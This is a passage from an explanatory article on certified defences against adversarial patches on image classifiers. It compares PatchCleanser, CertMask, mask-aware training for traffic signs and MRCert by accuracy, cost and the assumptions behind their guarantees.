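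Xiang and colleagues tested their defence on 1,000 ImageNet images, using patches computed on an undefended vision transformer. Measured accuracy was 77.2% when the attack tried one patch position and 69.9% when it tried ten positions with twice as many steps. Certified accuracy was 63.6%, and no attack within the threat model can push accuracy on these images below that.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

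The table compares certified defences for a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image. All the figures come from Xiang and colleagues, who measured the times on one graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 84.8% | none | 17 ms |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
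| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point but takes about 40 times as much computation as the undefended classifier. Most of that is the first round, which runs 36 classifications at 17 ms each, or about 600 ms in total. A camera recording 30 frames per second would capture about 20 new frames while the defence processed one. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames or spreading the work over several graphics cards.

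Using four masks is much faster, but each has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. The classifier makes more mistakes on the masked images, so fewer images pass the test.

The classifier and its training also matter. Certified accuracy was 53.0% with a ResNet in place of the transformer, and 41.6% if the ResNet had not been trained on partly masked images. Results varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every image of some classes, including hamsters, but only 4% of Appenzeller images (the Appenzeller is a Swiss dog breed). Masks probably do more harm when a label depends on a few details, and small objects can disappear under a mask.

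Certified accuracy fell further with larger patches, to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide (8% of the image) and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide (25%). Brown and colleagues' toaster patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work reliably, so the 62.1% figure doesn't apply to them.

### Can one round of masks be enough?

PatchCleanser was still the standard for comparison in 2025. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to classifiers that give several labels, called it the state of the art. Later that year, *CertMask* (AAAI 2026) reported 75.5% certified accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy for the same kind of patch. Its certified accuracy is the highest reported for this setting, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser's.

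CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that each possible patch is hidden by several of them (six in the main experiments). If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly six times, it returns that one, assuming it came from the six masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

With n masks, CertMask needs n classifications (O(n)), while PatchCleanser's second round can need a number proportional to n² (O(n²)). But CertMask uses far more masks. For a 2% patch, its masks are only 48 pixels wide, and its formula gives 42 × 28, or 1,176, of them. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, which need 36 classifications when the first-round predictions agree and at most 666 different ones otherwise. The CertMask paper gives no running times, so the claimed speed-up remains unproven. Xiang and colleagues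 had already described an O(n) version of PatchCleanser, which tests masks that give different predictions against each other, one pair at a time. It has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

A more serious problem is that, without a further argument, CertMask's 75.5% is not a guarantee of the same kind as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's theorems prove that its masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that its voting rule then returns the right label. Suppose the classifier correctly answers "banana" under six masks that hide the patch and a seventh that hides most of it, but answers "toaster" under the other 1,169. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the majority label, "toaster". This can happen even if the classifier is right on every masked version of the clean image.

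Some defences offer a weaker guarantee. Minority Reports, an earlier one, raises an alarm when masked images produce conflicting answers, but does not try to recover the correct label. With PatchCleanser's masks, it reached a certified accuracy of 74.3%. However, an attacker can set off the alarm at will, which is a serious problem for a driverless car. Research on such alarms continues, for example in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) weakens the guarantee differently, proving only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few.

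### Road signs with hidden digits

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to ordinarily trained sign classifiers. Against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, it certified only 1.7% of German road signs with a small network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. A single mask can hide the digits near the centre of a speed-limit sign, which the classifier needs to tell one limit from another. On the small network, the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

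The team then trained both networks on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. They changed nothing else, so the proof still applies.

| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |

Without any defence, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 76.6% accuracy under attack, so adding PatchCleanser slightly lowered its accuracy. The attack was also weak, because it computed each patch on the undefended network, at one random position and in 100 steps. The 85.7% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows the defence, whereas the 60.0% applies to that attacker too. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, tested 2,000 images and did not print any patches.

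Some signs may be impossible to certify this way. If two masks hide every digit on a speed limit sign, little or nothing is left to distinguish 30 from 80.

### When a sticker breaks the assumptions

A certificate depends on the defender knowing the maximum size, the shape and the number of the patches as they appear in the photograph. A sticker's size in the photograph changes with the camera's distance, so a sticker that is 32 pixels wide in one picture is 48 pixels wide when the camera is a third closer.

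PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, built for 32-pixel patches, can hide a 48-pixel patch only if, along each axis, the patch starts at most 16 pixels after a mask does. This covers 102 of the 177 possible positions along each axis, or about a third of all positions in the image. At the other positions, every mask leaves part of the patch visible, and the proof no longer applies. The defence may still give the right answer, but a strong patch could make the classifier label all 36 masked images "toaster". PatchCleanser would then return "toaster" after the first round, with no sign that anything was wrong. No mask can hide a patch more than 64 pixels wide.

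A cautious defender can plan for a larger patch. Xiang and colleagues found that assuming a patch four times its real area barely affected clean accuracy, although fewer images passed the test. Allowing for other shapes weakens the defence more. To protect against every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, from thin strips to squares, they used masks built for six rectangles. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8% for all these rectangles.

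Two patches are harder to defend against than one, because the defence needs a pair of masks to hide them and the test has to check combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations of up to four, compared with 666 of up to two. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches each covering 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch covering 2%.

A certificate for one small square doesn't cover several of the physical attacks described earlier. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers on a sign, or a poster the size of the whole sign. Sharif's eyeglass frames stretch across the face, so a mask that hid them would also hide the eyes. The dots Li and colleagues put on a lens appear all over the picture. Even a small sticker can change pixels outside its outline, by casting a shadow or causing the camera to adjust its exposure. Such changes are usually faint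 and may do no harm, but the proof assumes they don't exist.

### Certifying a photograph in use

PatchCleanser's test needs a clean image and its correct label, so a certified accuracy of 62.1% describes a set of test images. A camera operator can't use it to tell whether the answer for a new photograph is safe. The operator could use the classifier's answer for the unmasked photograph in place of the missing label, and check whether all the masked versions agree with it. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check can't certify a patched photograph if the clean image was certified and the patch changed the classifier's label. For example, if the classifier labels the unmasked photograph "toaster" but labels it "banana" when a mask hides the patch, the check fails. PatchCleanser would still return "banana", but the operator would have no certificate for it.

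MRCert can issue a certificate by using up to four masks and applying different tests to clean and patched photographs. If all the answers under two masks match the unmasked answer, it treats the photograph as clean. If not, it looks for a mask whose answer stays the same when it adds any two more, which suggests that this mask has hidden a single patch. It issues the certificate only if a stricter test with one more mask also succeeds.

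With this method, Zhou and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched ImageNet images, where PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. The patch was 16 pixels wide and covered about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image. The proof also assumes that every photograph the system receives is clean apart from at most one patch of the expected size.
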